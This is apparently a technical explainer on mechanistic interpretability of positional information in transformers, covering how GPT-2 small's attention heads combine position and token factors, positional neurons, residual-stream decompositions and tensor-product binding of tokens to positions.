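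| First | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |

If all three tokens were the same, the weights would be 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, which is the head's positional pattern. Moving the favoured token from first place to third would change the products to 1, 2 and 12 and give that token a weight of 0.80.

A head's positional pattern can depend on the destination token, but in GPT-2 small's first layer, each head's pattern keeps the same overall character across destination tokens. *Positional kernels of attention heads* likewise describes position preferences as remarkably consistent across queries.

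The total in the denominator depends on every token in the context, but for a head that spreads its attention widely, it barely changes from one text to another. If the positional pattern covers m tokens evenly and their content factors vary independently, the total has a standard deviation 1/√m times that of a single content factor. This ratio is about one-seventh for 50 tokens and nearly one-half for 5. A broad head therefore gives a source a weight close to p_j f_u divided by a constant for that destination. For a head that attends only to the last few tokens, the total must be calculated for each text.

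LayerNorm makes the factorization approximate, because the divisor σ at the source depends on both the source's token and position. The error is proportional to the size of the position score. With " the" as the destination token, this score is around 0 near position 500 and around 5 near position 1,000. A 15 per cent change in σ therefore has almost no effect near position 500, but near position 1,000 it can shift the score by 0.75, which changes the position factor about twofold. The error largely averages out in heads that attend to many tokens.

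### Twelve heads in four groups

The two factors sort the 12 heads of GPT-2 small's first layer, numbered 0 to 11, into four groups. The last column is an independent check from *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. For each current token, the check ranks all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by the token–token term and tests whether those that often come just before the current token in real text rank highly. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

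| Heads | Main behaviour | Scores for common word pairs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Attend mainly to the previous 5 tokens and detect known sequences | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Attention decays exponentially over about 50 tokens | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| 1, 5 | Attend almost entirely to copies of the current token | 0.40, 0.29 |
| 11 | Resembles the broad heads, but its role is unclear | 0.81 |

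Head 7 is the clearest case. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary are " sap" and "Al", which complete " sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top choices include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Researchers call this joining of fragments detokenization. Heads 1 and 5 score low because they rank a copy of the current token highest, and few words usually follow themselves.

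Heads 0, 6 and 11 score higher than heads 3 and 4, although they do not attend mainly to the last few tokens. The check does not account for position, but detokenization depends on both token and position. A head that favours "Liber" before "tarian" but spreads its attention over 50 tokens may pick up a "Liber" from two sentences earlier.

The groups also overlap. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* counts three heads that attend to copies of the current token. The third is probably head 10, which attends to a copy when there is one and otherwise attends quite evenly. Within the broad group, head 6 favours keywords and head 8 favours common function words. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles, so the labels describe a head's most visible pattern and may leave out much of what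 it does.

The factorization predicts that each of the six broad heads adds up one vector per token, with weights that fade over the last 50 tokens or so, and records very little about the tokens' order. A test used this prediction to estimate the activity of first-layer MLP neurons that respond to a type of text, such as religious writing. For a typical neuron, the estimate followed the overall rise and fall of its activity and mostly matched when it fired, but individual values were off by about 0.5 in either direction.

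### How a head comes to prefer nearby tokens

The broad and short-range heads both attend more to recent tokens, although GPT-2's design doesn't build in this bias. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* traces the bias to two components of the position embeddings.

The first pattern is linear. In heads such as 1 and 7, the dot product of the query bias with the keys of successive positions rises steadily along the sequence. Without the causal mask, this would favour the end of the context. The mask removes every position after the current one, so the most recent tokens have the highest remaining scores.

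A linear score also produces exponential decay. If the score rises by α per position, the current position i outweighs an earlier position j by a factor of

exp(αi) / exp(αj) = exp(α(i − j)),

which depends only on the distance between them. Attention that fades over 50 tokens needs α = 0.02, and attention that fades over 5 tokens needs α = 0.2. ALiBi builds the same kind of distance penalty into the attention score by design, whereas GPT-2 learned it through its position embeddings.

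The second component is the position–position term, which rises and falls in waves along the sequence but is also high near the current position. Adding the two components and applying the softmax nearly eliminates the waves. For example, a distant peak 5 below the highest score gets less than 1 per cent of the top position's weight.

These predictions come from the weights alone. At position 500 in real text, head 7's average attention follows them closely, but head 1 attends mostly to the current token instead. Head 1's token–token term for identical tokens reaches about 100 before the division by 8, while its position–position term varies only between about −40 and 0.

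### A puzzle about the previous token

Many later computations depend on which token came just before the current one. To copy a phrase, for instance, a model must use what followed each word the last time it occurred. GPT-2 small has several previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token one step back. The clearest examples are in the third, fourth and fifth layers. An obvious explanation is that these heads compare position embeddings.

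An experiment on GPT-2 small tested this by replacing every ten consecutive rows of the table P with their average, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head that relied only on P could no longer distinguish which of the ten came last. Yet the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads and the model's output hardly changed. When prompted to repeat a string that began with "apple orange", the model still gave "apple" a probability of more than 99 per cent, and it switched to "orange" when the order was reversed. Its performance began to break down only when the groups reached 50 to 100 positions.

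The causal mask can help distinguish positions that have identical embeddings. Suppose the first ten positions all carry the value 0, the next ten all carry 1, and a head in an early layer attends equally to every permitted position. Its output is 1/11 (about 0.09) at the 11th position, 2/12 (about 0.17) at the 12th, and 3/13 (about 0.23) at the 13th. These positions now have different values in the residual stream, which heads in later layers can read.

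A second intervention left P intact but, at every fifth position, stopped the heads in the first four layers from attending to the previous position. The cleanest previous-token head, in the fifth layer, then lost its regular pattern. This confirms that the head depends on what earlier layers write, but it doesn't show what they write, because blocking attention to the previous token also removes information about which token it was.

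The earlier previous-token heads, such as head 2 in the third layer, find the previous token indirectly. Their scores rise towards later positions, as in the first layer's linear component, and the mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would then score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches it, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. This method fails when a token occurs twice in a row, because the heads then lower the previous token's score too. The fifth-layer head makes fewer mistakes because it combines the results of several earlier heads.

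Heads in the first layer have no earlier attention to draw on, so they get positional information only from P and the mask. Even so, blurring P made little visible difference to most of them. It did matter for heads 4 and 7, which are short-range heads, for which a difference of a few positions is decisive. A position factor that decays exponentially over 50 tokens falls by only 18 per cent across ten positions, whereas one that decays over 5 tokens falls by 86 per cent.

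### Evidence from the weight matrices

The first layer's weight matrices also appear to treat the token and position parts differently. One can test this by comparing the input directions that a matrix amplifies most with the leading directions of E and P.

- The query and key matrices strongly amplify the top few directions of P.
- The query, key and value matrices all strongly amplify the leading directions of E.
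- The first MLP matrix also favours the leading directions of E, and it amplifies the leading directions of P least.

This fits the idea that position helps determine where a head attends, while token information makes up much of what the head copies. It also suggests that the first MLP processes a word in much the same way wherever the word appears.

The gains of the first LayerNorm are smaller on the coordinates where the position embeddings vary most, so they scale position down before any head reads it. Later LayerNorms mostly change only a few unusual coordinates. A small gain doesn't have to weaken position in the scores, because the next matrix can compensate. A gain of 0.5 followed by a weight of 2 has the same effect as a gain and a weight of 1. An overlap calculated from the weight matrix alone is therefore incomplete, because the scores depend on the product of the gains and the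 weights.

The gains may still help separate token and position information. The queries, keys and values are all computed from the same normalized vector, so a small gain on the coordinates that carry position weakens it in all three. If training then enlarged only the query and key weights on those coordinates, position would remain strong in the attention scores and weak in the values. Multiplying each weight matrix by the gains and repeating the comparison would show whether this happens.

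### The first and last positions

All these approximations are least reliable at the first position, where the position embedding has exceptionally high variance, so σ is larger than anywhere else. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* therefore used a second constant, shared by the first position and end-of-text tokens, and removed these special cases one by one towards the end of fine-tuning.

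The larger divisor also changes how much attention the first position receives. Its position score in the first layer is negative before the division, so a larger divisor brings it closer to zero. Tripling the divisor would raise a score of −6 to −2 and multiply its exponential by about 55. As the context grows, the linear preference for recent tokens can outweigh this effect.

Treating the denominator as constant also fails near the start of a text. Texts given to GPT-2 usually begin with the end-of-text token, which has a large content factor in the broad heads. For roughly the first 50 tokens, it takes a substantial share of these heads' attention, so they pass on less information about the other words.

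GPT-2 was never trained to predict a 1,025th token, so training probably did little to shape the final position embedding. This embedding has very low variance, and when the final position is the destination, the position–position scores are flat and close to zero.

The first position is also the main exception to the finding that the first MLP does not use position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured how much tokens in the second half of a 40-token text attend to the first position in layers 4 to 11, then changed the model in several ways.

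| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56% |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 2% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of the first two positions | 4% |
| Swap the original position directions in the MLP's output instead | 56% |
| Skip every MLP | 28% |

The position embedding causes the effect, and the token at that position hardly matters. Later layers respond to the first position embedding mainly after the first MLP has transformed it. The study approximates the transformed signal as P[i] + MLP(P[i]) and compares it with the change that adding P[i] makes to a real token's vector after the MLP. The median cosine similarity is above 0.99 at the first position and above 0.82 at all other positions. The 0.82 figure is only modest evidence, because both vectors contain P[i] and would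 be similar even if the MLP's contributions differed.

At the first position, three coordinates of the transformed signal are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. One of them, coordinate 138, varies little across the position embeddings, so the MLP probably produces most of its value at the first position.

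## What becomes of the two parts in deeper layers

After the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of one row of E, one row of P, and the vectors that attention heads and MLPs have added. These added vectors depend on both token and position, so researchers can't look up the position part of the result in a table. They have to estimate it, usually by averaging the residual stream at each position over many texts.

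### Position as an average

Song and Zhong apply the same decomposition to every layer as to the input sum. If h(c, i) is the vector at position i of text c, they write

h(c, i) = μ + pos(i) + ctx(c) + resid(c, i).

As before, μ is the global mean, the position part pos(i) is the average for position i minus μ, the context part ctx(c) is the average for text c minus μ, and resid(c, i) is the remainder.

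Here is the arithmetic for a single coordinate, with two texts and three positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Text B | 5 | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The position parts are −3, 0 and 3, and the context parts are −2 and 2. The 19 in text B equals 10 + 3 + 2 + 4, so its remainder is 4.

The average rises by 3 per position, but text A falls slowly and text B rises by 7. Without the remainders, text A's values would be 5, 8, 11 and text B's would be 9, 12, 15, and all the averages in the table would stay the same. In this example, the remainder accounts for 52 per cent of the variance, position for 29 per cent and context for 19 per cent.

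### Four models compared

Song and Zhong ran the decomposition on 6,400 text samples per model, using up to 512 positions. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the measurements. These are their results for web text, averaged over layers:

| Model | How position enters | Effective rank of position part | Relative size of position part | Position–context cosine |
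|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.051 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM (560 million parameters) | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.190 |

The effective rank of the position parts is the number of their singular values that stand out from noise. In most layers of these models, the position parts lie along a smooth curve, often a spiral. In GPT-2, this curve must reflect positional information that the layers write themselves, not just P from the input, because the vectors after the first layer are about 11 times as long as those at the input and nearly perpendicular to them, yet the relative size of the position part hardly changes.

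The relative size is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by that of the complete vectors (minus μ). It depends only on the strongest direction of each, so it doesn't measure position's share of the variance. Suppose position has a variance of 100 along one direction and everything else has a variance of 1 along each of 768 directions. The relative size is then √(100/101), or 0.995, although position accounts for only 12 per cent of the total variance. At GPT-2's input the measured value is 1.000, even though the token embeddings there are nearly as long as the position embeddings.

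The average of 0.84 also hides a large change with depth.

| Layers completed in GPT-2 small | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.480 | 0.075 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.489 | 0.442 | 0.386 | 0.303 | 0.123 |

Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position in the final layer, because the vectors there only have to predict the next token. The ratio would also fall if the position part kept its size while the rest of the vector grew, so these figures don't show that later layers erase position.

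BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to the stream, so their layers must get positional information through attention. At their inputs, the relative size of the positional part is only 0.012 for BLOOM and 0.038 for Llama 2, which is what averaging produces by chance. At every later depth measured on web text, it is at least 0.138 for BLOOM and 0.146 for Llama 2.

In Llama 2, though, nearly all the variance of the position part lies along one direction. The other eight or so directions stand out from noise but have far less variance. Song and Zhong also report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is about 2 in most layers of GPT-2 and almost exactly 1 at most depths of Llama 2. A few positions with extremely long vectors could produce a value this close to 1.

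Song and Zhong describe these cosines in one place as averages and in another as the largest absolute cosine over all pairs. On either reading, GPT-2's position and context parts are close to perpendicular. If its 0.051 is an average, it is slightly above chance, since random vectors with 768 coordinates have an average absolute cosine of 0.029. If it is a maximum, it is about half the random baseline of 0.1 that they give. Llama 2's 0.190 is far above the average expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, about 0.012.

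The context parts mostly reflect the topic. In GPT-2, the context parts of samples from the same document have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for samples from different documents.

### Why a smooth curve needs few directions

For the learned table P, a low rank follows if the dot product of two rows depends only on their distance and changes slowly with it. Song and Zhong prove a version that does not need the condition about distance. Let G be the table of cosines between the position parts at T positions. They show that k slow cosine waves can reproduce G with an error, as a fraction of T, of at most

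6 · S / (8k)^m,

where S is the largest m-th difference between neighbouring entries of G along both its rows and its columns, scaled by the number of positions. If the entries change gradually, S is moderate and the bound shrinks quickly as k grows. Doubling the number of waves cuts it fourfold for m = 2 and sixteenfold for m = 4. Since k waves span at most k dimensions, a smooth table has to be close to one of low rank.

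GPT-2 fits this well. The three lowest frequencies account for 95.4 per cent of the squared frequency coefficients of its table, and the ten lowest for 99.7 per cent.

The theorem assumes smoothness and does not explain where it comes from. Song and Zhong's tests on unfamiliar input are evidence against the idea that the position parts only reflect which words tend to occur where, such as titles at the start of a text. On computer code, the ten lowest frequencies still account for 99.5 per cent in GPT-2, though only 70.2 per cent in BERT. On sequences of random tokens, where no token is more likely at one position than at another, they account for 95.6 per cent in BLOOM.

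### Separate factors in the attention score

As in the first layer, each attention score in a deeper layer expands into four terms, but the context part and remainder together replace the token embedding. The softmax again turns these terms into factors. But all four terms use the same weight matrix W, so a change to W that focuses a head's attention more sharply on nearby positions could also change how much attention it gives to different words.

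Song and Zhong prove that near-orthogonality limits this side effect. Write each vector as x = c + t, where c is the content and t the position part, and suppose that W is the sum of four matrices, each built from only a few content or position directions. Then

exp(x W x′ᵀ) ≈ exp(c W₁ c′ᵀ) · exp(c W₂ t′ᵀ) · exp(t W₃ c′ᵀ) · exp(t W₄ t′ᵀ),

with a relative error at most proportional to the largest overlap between a content direction and a position direction. Each factor now has a matrix of its own, which training can adjust almost independently of the others.

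The simplest position matrix is W₄ = uᵀv, where u and v are position directions of length 1. The score it gives two vectors is the first vector's component along u times the second's component along v. If no content vector overlaps with a position direction by more than 0.05, content in one of the vectors can change the score by at most 0.05, which changes the exponential by about 5 per cent. The interaction between content in both vectors can change the score by at most 0.0025.

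The result holds for vectors of length 1 or less and weights of limited size. If a head scaled its scores up twentyfold, the error of 0.05 would grow to 1, and the exponential would be off by a factor of 2.7. The theorem explains only how a model could benefit from near-orthogonality. Song and Zhong call it a preliminary account of why training produces near-orthogonality.

GPT-2's weights resemble the assumed form. In most heads, W is roughly a diagonal matrix plus a matrix confined to about 20 position directions. The diagonal part compares each coordinate of one vector with the same coordinate of the other, so it can strengthen or weaken matches between similar tokens.

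The four terms also help explain what individual heads do. GPT-2 copies repeated phrases using induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Song and Zhong looked at three attention patterns involved in this kind of copying. The position–position term dominates in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content term dominates in heads that attend to an identical token or to the token after it. Induction heads therefore work by matching tokens rather than by attending a fixed distance back.

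*Positional kernels of attention heads* describes position preferences in the first layer, and similar preferences continue in later layers. In more than 43 per cent of all GPT-2 heads, the position–position term is highest at the current position for over 80 per cent of positions. The term changes smoothly with position, so nearby positions score almost as high and these heads favour recent text. The pattern is most common in the early layers.

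### A transformer trained on addition

The smooth curve does not appear in every transformer. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer model with 256 dimensions on sums of 5- to 10-digit numbers, written one character at a time, such as "48213+90577=138790". The model got more than 99 per cent of new sums of that size right. The table of cosines between its position parts was jagged, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of it.

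The model also failed on shorter numbers, and so did a version with RoPE, whose tables were similarly jagged.

| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position embeddings | 32.6% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| RoPE | 35.6% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 38.5% |

Song and Zhong believe that the lack of smoothness is probably an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler cause. In training, the first five characters were always digits, so the model never saw a plus sign at the fourth position, where it appears in a sum of three-digit numbers. A model with perfectly smooth position parts might fail for the same reason.

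Jagged position parts may even help with addition, because neighbouring positions have different roles in a sum and confusing the tens digit with the hundreds digit gives a wrong answer.

### What the remainder can show

Any set of vectors, even random ones, can be split into the four terms, so the split itself is not evidence about how a model works. The low rank, the smooth curve and the small cosines are real findings, because random vectors would not produce them together. But they describe averages. A deep vector is mostly a position part plus a context part only if the remainder is small, and Song and Zhong find that the remainder is "not negligible" and contains information about individual tokens.

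A large remainder doesn't show that position and content interact, either. Suppose that in one coordinate the token "big" has the value 4 and "dog" has 0, and that the two position embeddings are 0 and 1. The input values are 4 and 1 for "big dog" and 0 and 5 for "dog big". Both texts average 2.5, so the context parts are zero, and the position parts are −0.5 and 0.5. The remainders are 2 and −2 for the first text and −2 and 2 for the second. All the information about the words ends up in the remainder, even though each input value is the sum of a token value and a position value.

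A better test for GPT-2 would keep the text fixed and change only the position embeddings, for example by starting at row 100 of P instead of row 0. If position were still a separate additive part in layer 6, the change in each vector there would depend only on its position. Any difference in that change between texts at the same position would directly measure the interaction.

### Neurons that respond to position

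Some MLP neurons depend on position so strongly that the text hardly matters. A neuron is one entry of the vector between the MLP's two matrices. In Meta's OPT models it is either zero or positive, and when it is positive it adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its value. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded when each neuron was active in texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each neuron they calculated the mutual information between activity and position,

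I = average over i of [ f_i ln(f_i / f) + (1 − f_i) ln((1 − f_i) / (1 − f)) ],

where f_i is how often the neuron is active at position i and f is how often it is active overall. The result is 0 if position makes no difference and 0.69 if the neuron is always on at half the positions and always off at the rest.

They counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05. That is a fairly low threshold. A neuron active 66 per cent of the time in the first half of a text and 34 per cent in the second would pass it, though its behaviour could still depend mostly on the words. The strongest examples are always on or always off over whole ranges of positions, whatever the text.

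Ten such neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model have active ranges with similar shapes, shifted relative to one another. Together the neurons cover all positions, and none is redundant. Just two neurons with shifted ranges can mark four stretches of text: one where only the first is on, one where both are, one where only the second is, and one where neither is. Luo and Love found no periodic pattern in this model's position embeddings, so neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text don't seem to require a helix like GPT-2's.

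These repeating patterns are the most common kind of positional neuron in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters and are absent from larger ones. The larger models rely more on neurons that distinguish early from late positions or whose activity changes gradually. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models depend less on exact position. When they trained their own 125-million-parameter model, the repeating patterns were missing after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. Other positional neurons appeared much earlier.

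Position neurons are common in roughly the first third of the layers, then become rarer, then increase again in weaker forms. They don't appear to promote any meaningful set of next tokens, which suggests that they supply positional information to later layers. Voita and colleagues did not switch the neurons off to test whether later layers need that information.

The same study found neurons that may remove the token part. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Over 80 per cent of them add a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that their purpose is to remove the current word while the model builds its prediction of the next one. But OPT, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings, so a vector that cancels the embedding of "title" also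 lowers the chance of predicting "title" again. The neurons may exist for either purpose.

### Finding a position subspace without labels

Song and Zhong's method requires each vector's position to compute its averages. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use only the vectors themselves. They rotate the residual stream and split the rotated coordinates into blocks, choosing the rotation so that each vector has a close neighbour within every block. Vectors from many different texts nearly coincide in a block that holds only position, but close neighbours are rarer in a block that mixes position with the current word, because they have to match in both. The method merges two blocks when they share too much information.

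They first tested the idea in a toy model like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two independent groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, features within each group overlapped, but the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces. This setup is much closer to the case of one token and one position than the earlier toy models, where features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions. The result suggests that two independent groups will separate if features in the same group are never active together.

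In GPT-2 small, the method split the residual stream after the fifth layer into 11 blocks. A 96-dimensional block mostly holds the current token, a 64-dimensional block holds the previous token, and two 32-dimensional blocks hold the topic and the position, respectively. For the word "a" at about position 118 in a text about licences, the nearest vectors in the position block were those of different words in unrelated texts, all at about the same position. The method also found a 32-dimensional position block after the tenth layer.

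This evidence concerns individual vectors, so it supports a separate position part more directly than averages do. But it consists of selected examples, and Huang and Hahn do not report how accurately the block identifies position in general. The method also forces all blocks to be perpendicular, so the right angles between them are not a finding about the model. The size of 32 is not very informative either, because it is the smallest the method allows. Song and Zhong's estimates for the same depths are 11 and 9 directions.

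Sparse autoencoders are another common way to find structure without labels. They rebuild each vector from a few features chosen from a long list, each with a fixed direction. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* studies the positional features that such an autoencoder learns from GPT-2 small's input sum. The method suits position less well than words because position follows a smooth curve with no natural breaks. Separate features have to cover the curve piece by piece, and some could mix a range of positions with certain words.

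One can check for such mixing by calculating the share of each feature's variation that position explains. If the separation is clean, that share will be close to 0 or 100 per cent for every feature. Features extracted from the queries and keys of a head in a two-layer model come fairly close to this. They recovered more than 120 of 128 positions, and typically a feature's 20 strongest activations all fell at one position and depended weakly on the token.

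### Information a model holds and information it uses

A model can also represent positional information that P does not contain, such as which word of a sentence a token belongs to. An informal experiment on GPT-2 small tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Each input was a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. The probe used the vector at each word's last token, about a third of the way through the model, to predict the word's place among the seven.

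A word's number can often be predicted from its position in the sequence. Predictions based on position alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for blind guessing. The informative comparison is therefore between words that end at the same position but differ in number, such as the second word of one sequence and the third word of another. For these words, the probe's predictions still leaned towards the right answer, clearly for the first few words and weakly for later ones. Some of this success may come from a simpler clue, which is whether the word's last token begins with a space. If it does, the word has only one token, which makes a higher word number more likely at any given position.

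Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. It might be a by-product of other computations, one that no later layer uses. Researchers have to change the information and watch the output to find out whether the model uses it.

Huang and Hahn did this for the order of two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. After the ninth layer, they replaced the contents of one 32-dimensional block with those from the same sentence with the names swapped in that clause. The difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by 2.31, while replacing the next most influential block changed it by 0.78. The model therefore uses this kind of position. The signal has the same effect when researchers move it to a sentence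 where the names are at different positions in the sequence, so it encodes their order, not a row of P.

They did not run this kind of test on the block that holds position in the sequence. One could replace its contents at position 118 with those from position 565, leave the other blocks alone, and see whether later heads still attend to nearby tokens. A much smaller shift would probably have little effect on GPT-2's predictions, since those predictions barely changed when groups of ten neighbouring positions shared one embedding.

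## Several tokens and positions in one vector

At the input, each residual vector contains one token embedding and one position embedding, so their sum is enough to show which token is at which position. Attention then copies information from many positions into one vector. A plain sum of several token embeddings and several position embeddings doesn't show which token belongs to which position.

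### One sum for two orders

Suppose token a is at position 1, token b is at position 2, and a first-layer head attends equally to both. Leave out LayerNorm, and let W be the head's value matrix multiplied by its output matrix. The head adds

½(E[a] + P[1])W + ½(E[b] + P[2])W = ½(E[a] + E[b] + P[1] + P[2])W

to the stream at the current position. Swapping a and b changes nothing on the right-hand side. The vector shows that a and b both occurred and that the head attended to positions 1 and 2, but not which token was at which position. With six different tokens, 720 orders give the same sum. More dimensions don't help, and neither does a nonlinear reader, because the two orders produce identical vectors.

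Unequal attention weights preserve some information about token order. If the head gives the later position a weight of 0.6 and the earlier one 0.4, the later token has the larger share. But with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four positions, the sequences "abba" and "baab" produce the same mixture, half a and half b. The weights also depend on the tokens themselves, so a token can have a large share because it is recent or because the head gives that kind of token more weight.

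An MLP could avoid the problem by giving every token-position pair its own vector before attention mixes them, but GPT-2 small would need 51 million such vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) objects that this kind of solution also ignores how the pairs are related, so "dog" at position 7 would have nothing in common with "dog" at position 8.

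### Binding a token to its position

The usual remedy is binding, which combines each token with its position by multiplication before adding the results. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed doing this with tensor products. He called the content a filler and its place in the structure a role. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r is a table of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r.

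Take a = (2, 1) and b = (0, 3), with role vectors (1, 1) for the first position and (1, −1) for the second. Plain addition of the tokens gives (2, 4) in either order. The sums of tensor products differ:

| | "ab" | "ba" |
|---|---|---|
| First token coordinate | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Second token coordinate | 4, −2 | 4, 2 |

Averaging the two numbers in each row gives the token at the first position, which is (2, 1) for "ab" and (0, 3) for "ba". Half their difference gives the token at the second position. Recovering a token this way is called unbinding. In general, unbinding multiplies the table by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role's vector and 0 with every other role vector. Such a vector exists for every role if and only if the role vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more roles than dimensions in a role vector.

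A network can also pass each token through a matrix specific to its position and add the results:

E[a]M₁ + E[b]M₂.

Flattening the tensor product of a token vector and its position code into one long vector, then multiplying by a fixed matrix, has the same effect as multiplying the token vector by a matrix that depends on its position. If the position codes are one-hot, the tensor product puts each token vector in its own block of coordinates, which is the same as concatenating them.

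The two orders now give the same vector only if

(E[a] − E[b])(M₁ − M₂) = 0.

Under plain addition both matrices are the identity, so this holds for every pair of tokens.

### What binding costs

A linear map can recover every token exactly only if the outputs of the position matrices lie in independent subspaces, so the dimensions they need add together. If each token keeps 64 dimensions, ten positions take 640 of GPT-2 small's 768 and leave 128 for everything else. Twelve positions fill the stream, and all 1,024 positions would need 65,536 dimensions. If each token kept all 768 dimensions, only one token would fit.

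Overlapping subspaces, as in superposition, need fewer dimensions than separate ones. They can work because a component reading one position only has to distinguish among 50,257 tokens. Suppose the token embeddings are random vectors of length 1 and each position matrix is a random rotation of the whole stream. To read one position, a component undoes its rotation and compares the result with every token embedding. With ten positions, the correct token scores about 1 and the best wrong token about 0.5, so errors are very rare. With 30 positions, the best wrong token scores about 0.8, and because the scores vary, it beats the correct one roughly a fifth of the time.

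### One matrix for each head

Attention heads already contain matrices that can do this. When a previous-token head at position i attends to token a just before token b, the stream becomes

E[b] + P[i] + E[a]W + P[i−1]W,

again leaving out LayerNorm. The current token arrives unchanged, while the previous token has gone through W. If W writes to directions that the current token uses little, later layers can read both tokens and tell which came first. If W were the identity matrix, "ab" and "ba" would again give the same token sum.

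In GPT-2 small, W's output spans at most 64 dimensions, because each head's value vector has 64 coordinates. The head therefore compresses the token embedding, but 64 dimensions are enough to identify a token when there is little noise. Huang and Hahn's 64-dimensional block for the previous token fits this account, although their method allows only coarse block sizes.

The role is "one before the current token", not "position 499", so the model can use the same matrix W throughout the text instead of a separate one for each of its 1,024 positions. But a head applies the same W to every position it attends to, so GPT-2's broad first-layer heads keep little of the tokens' order. To keep two earlier tokens distinct, the model needs two heads with different matrices, or source vectors that earlier layers have already made different.

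### Linear probes as unbinding

Zhang and McCoy tested whether trained networks store several items this way. Their simplest cases are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a vector of 256 numbers after each one. They trained three types of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. After the last token, a second network has to write out the whole answer from the final vector, so that vector must contain all six tokens in order.

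Zhang and McCoy then fitted these vectors with a formula that multiplies a sum of six tensor products by a learned matrix and adds a constant. When the second network received the formula's output instead of the real vector, it still produced the correct answer 99.97 per cent of the time on average.

They also looked at transformers, using 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef," which combine 77 occupations with five verbs. The roles are subject, verb and object. In language models, they used the formula to approximate the vector at the full stop, which comes after all three words. The formula explained 64 to 74 per cent of the variance there, and 90 to 94 per cent in three models built to turn whole sentences into vectors.

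If the formula is right, a linear probe for the token at position 3 performs unbinding and can be constructed from the formula alone. The probe first undoes the learned matrix as well as possible, then unbinds position 3, and finally compares the result with the vector for each possible token. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix and a constant. The next table compares these constructed probes with probes trained in the usual way. The figures for recurrent models are averages over both tasks and all six positions.

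| Model | Read from the vector | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Token at a position | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GRU (recurrent) | Token at a position | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Token at a position | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
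| Qwen3-8B | Subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

The constructed probes also tend to fail where the trained ones do. For the first token in the GRU that reverses sequences, the trained probe gets 58.7 per cent and the constructed one 57.3 per cent. But that GRU reverses every test sequence correctly, so the vector contains the token in a form that a linear probe can't fully read.

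The tensor product in the recurrent experiments has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, far more than the 256 numbers in the vector. Zhang and McCoy do not firmly explain why undoing the learned matrix often works anyway, but they suggest that the products may not fill the whole space. The count supports this, since twenty tokens at six positions make only 120 different products, which span at most 120 dimensions.

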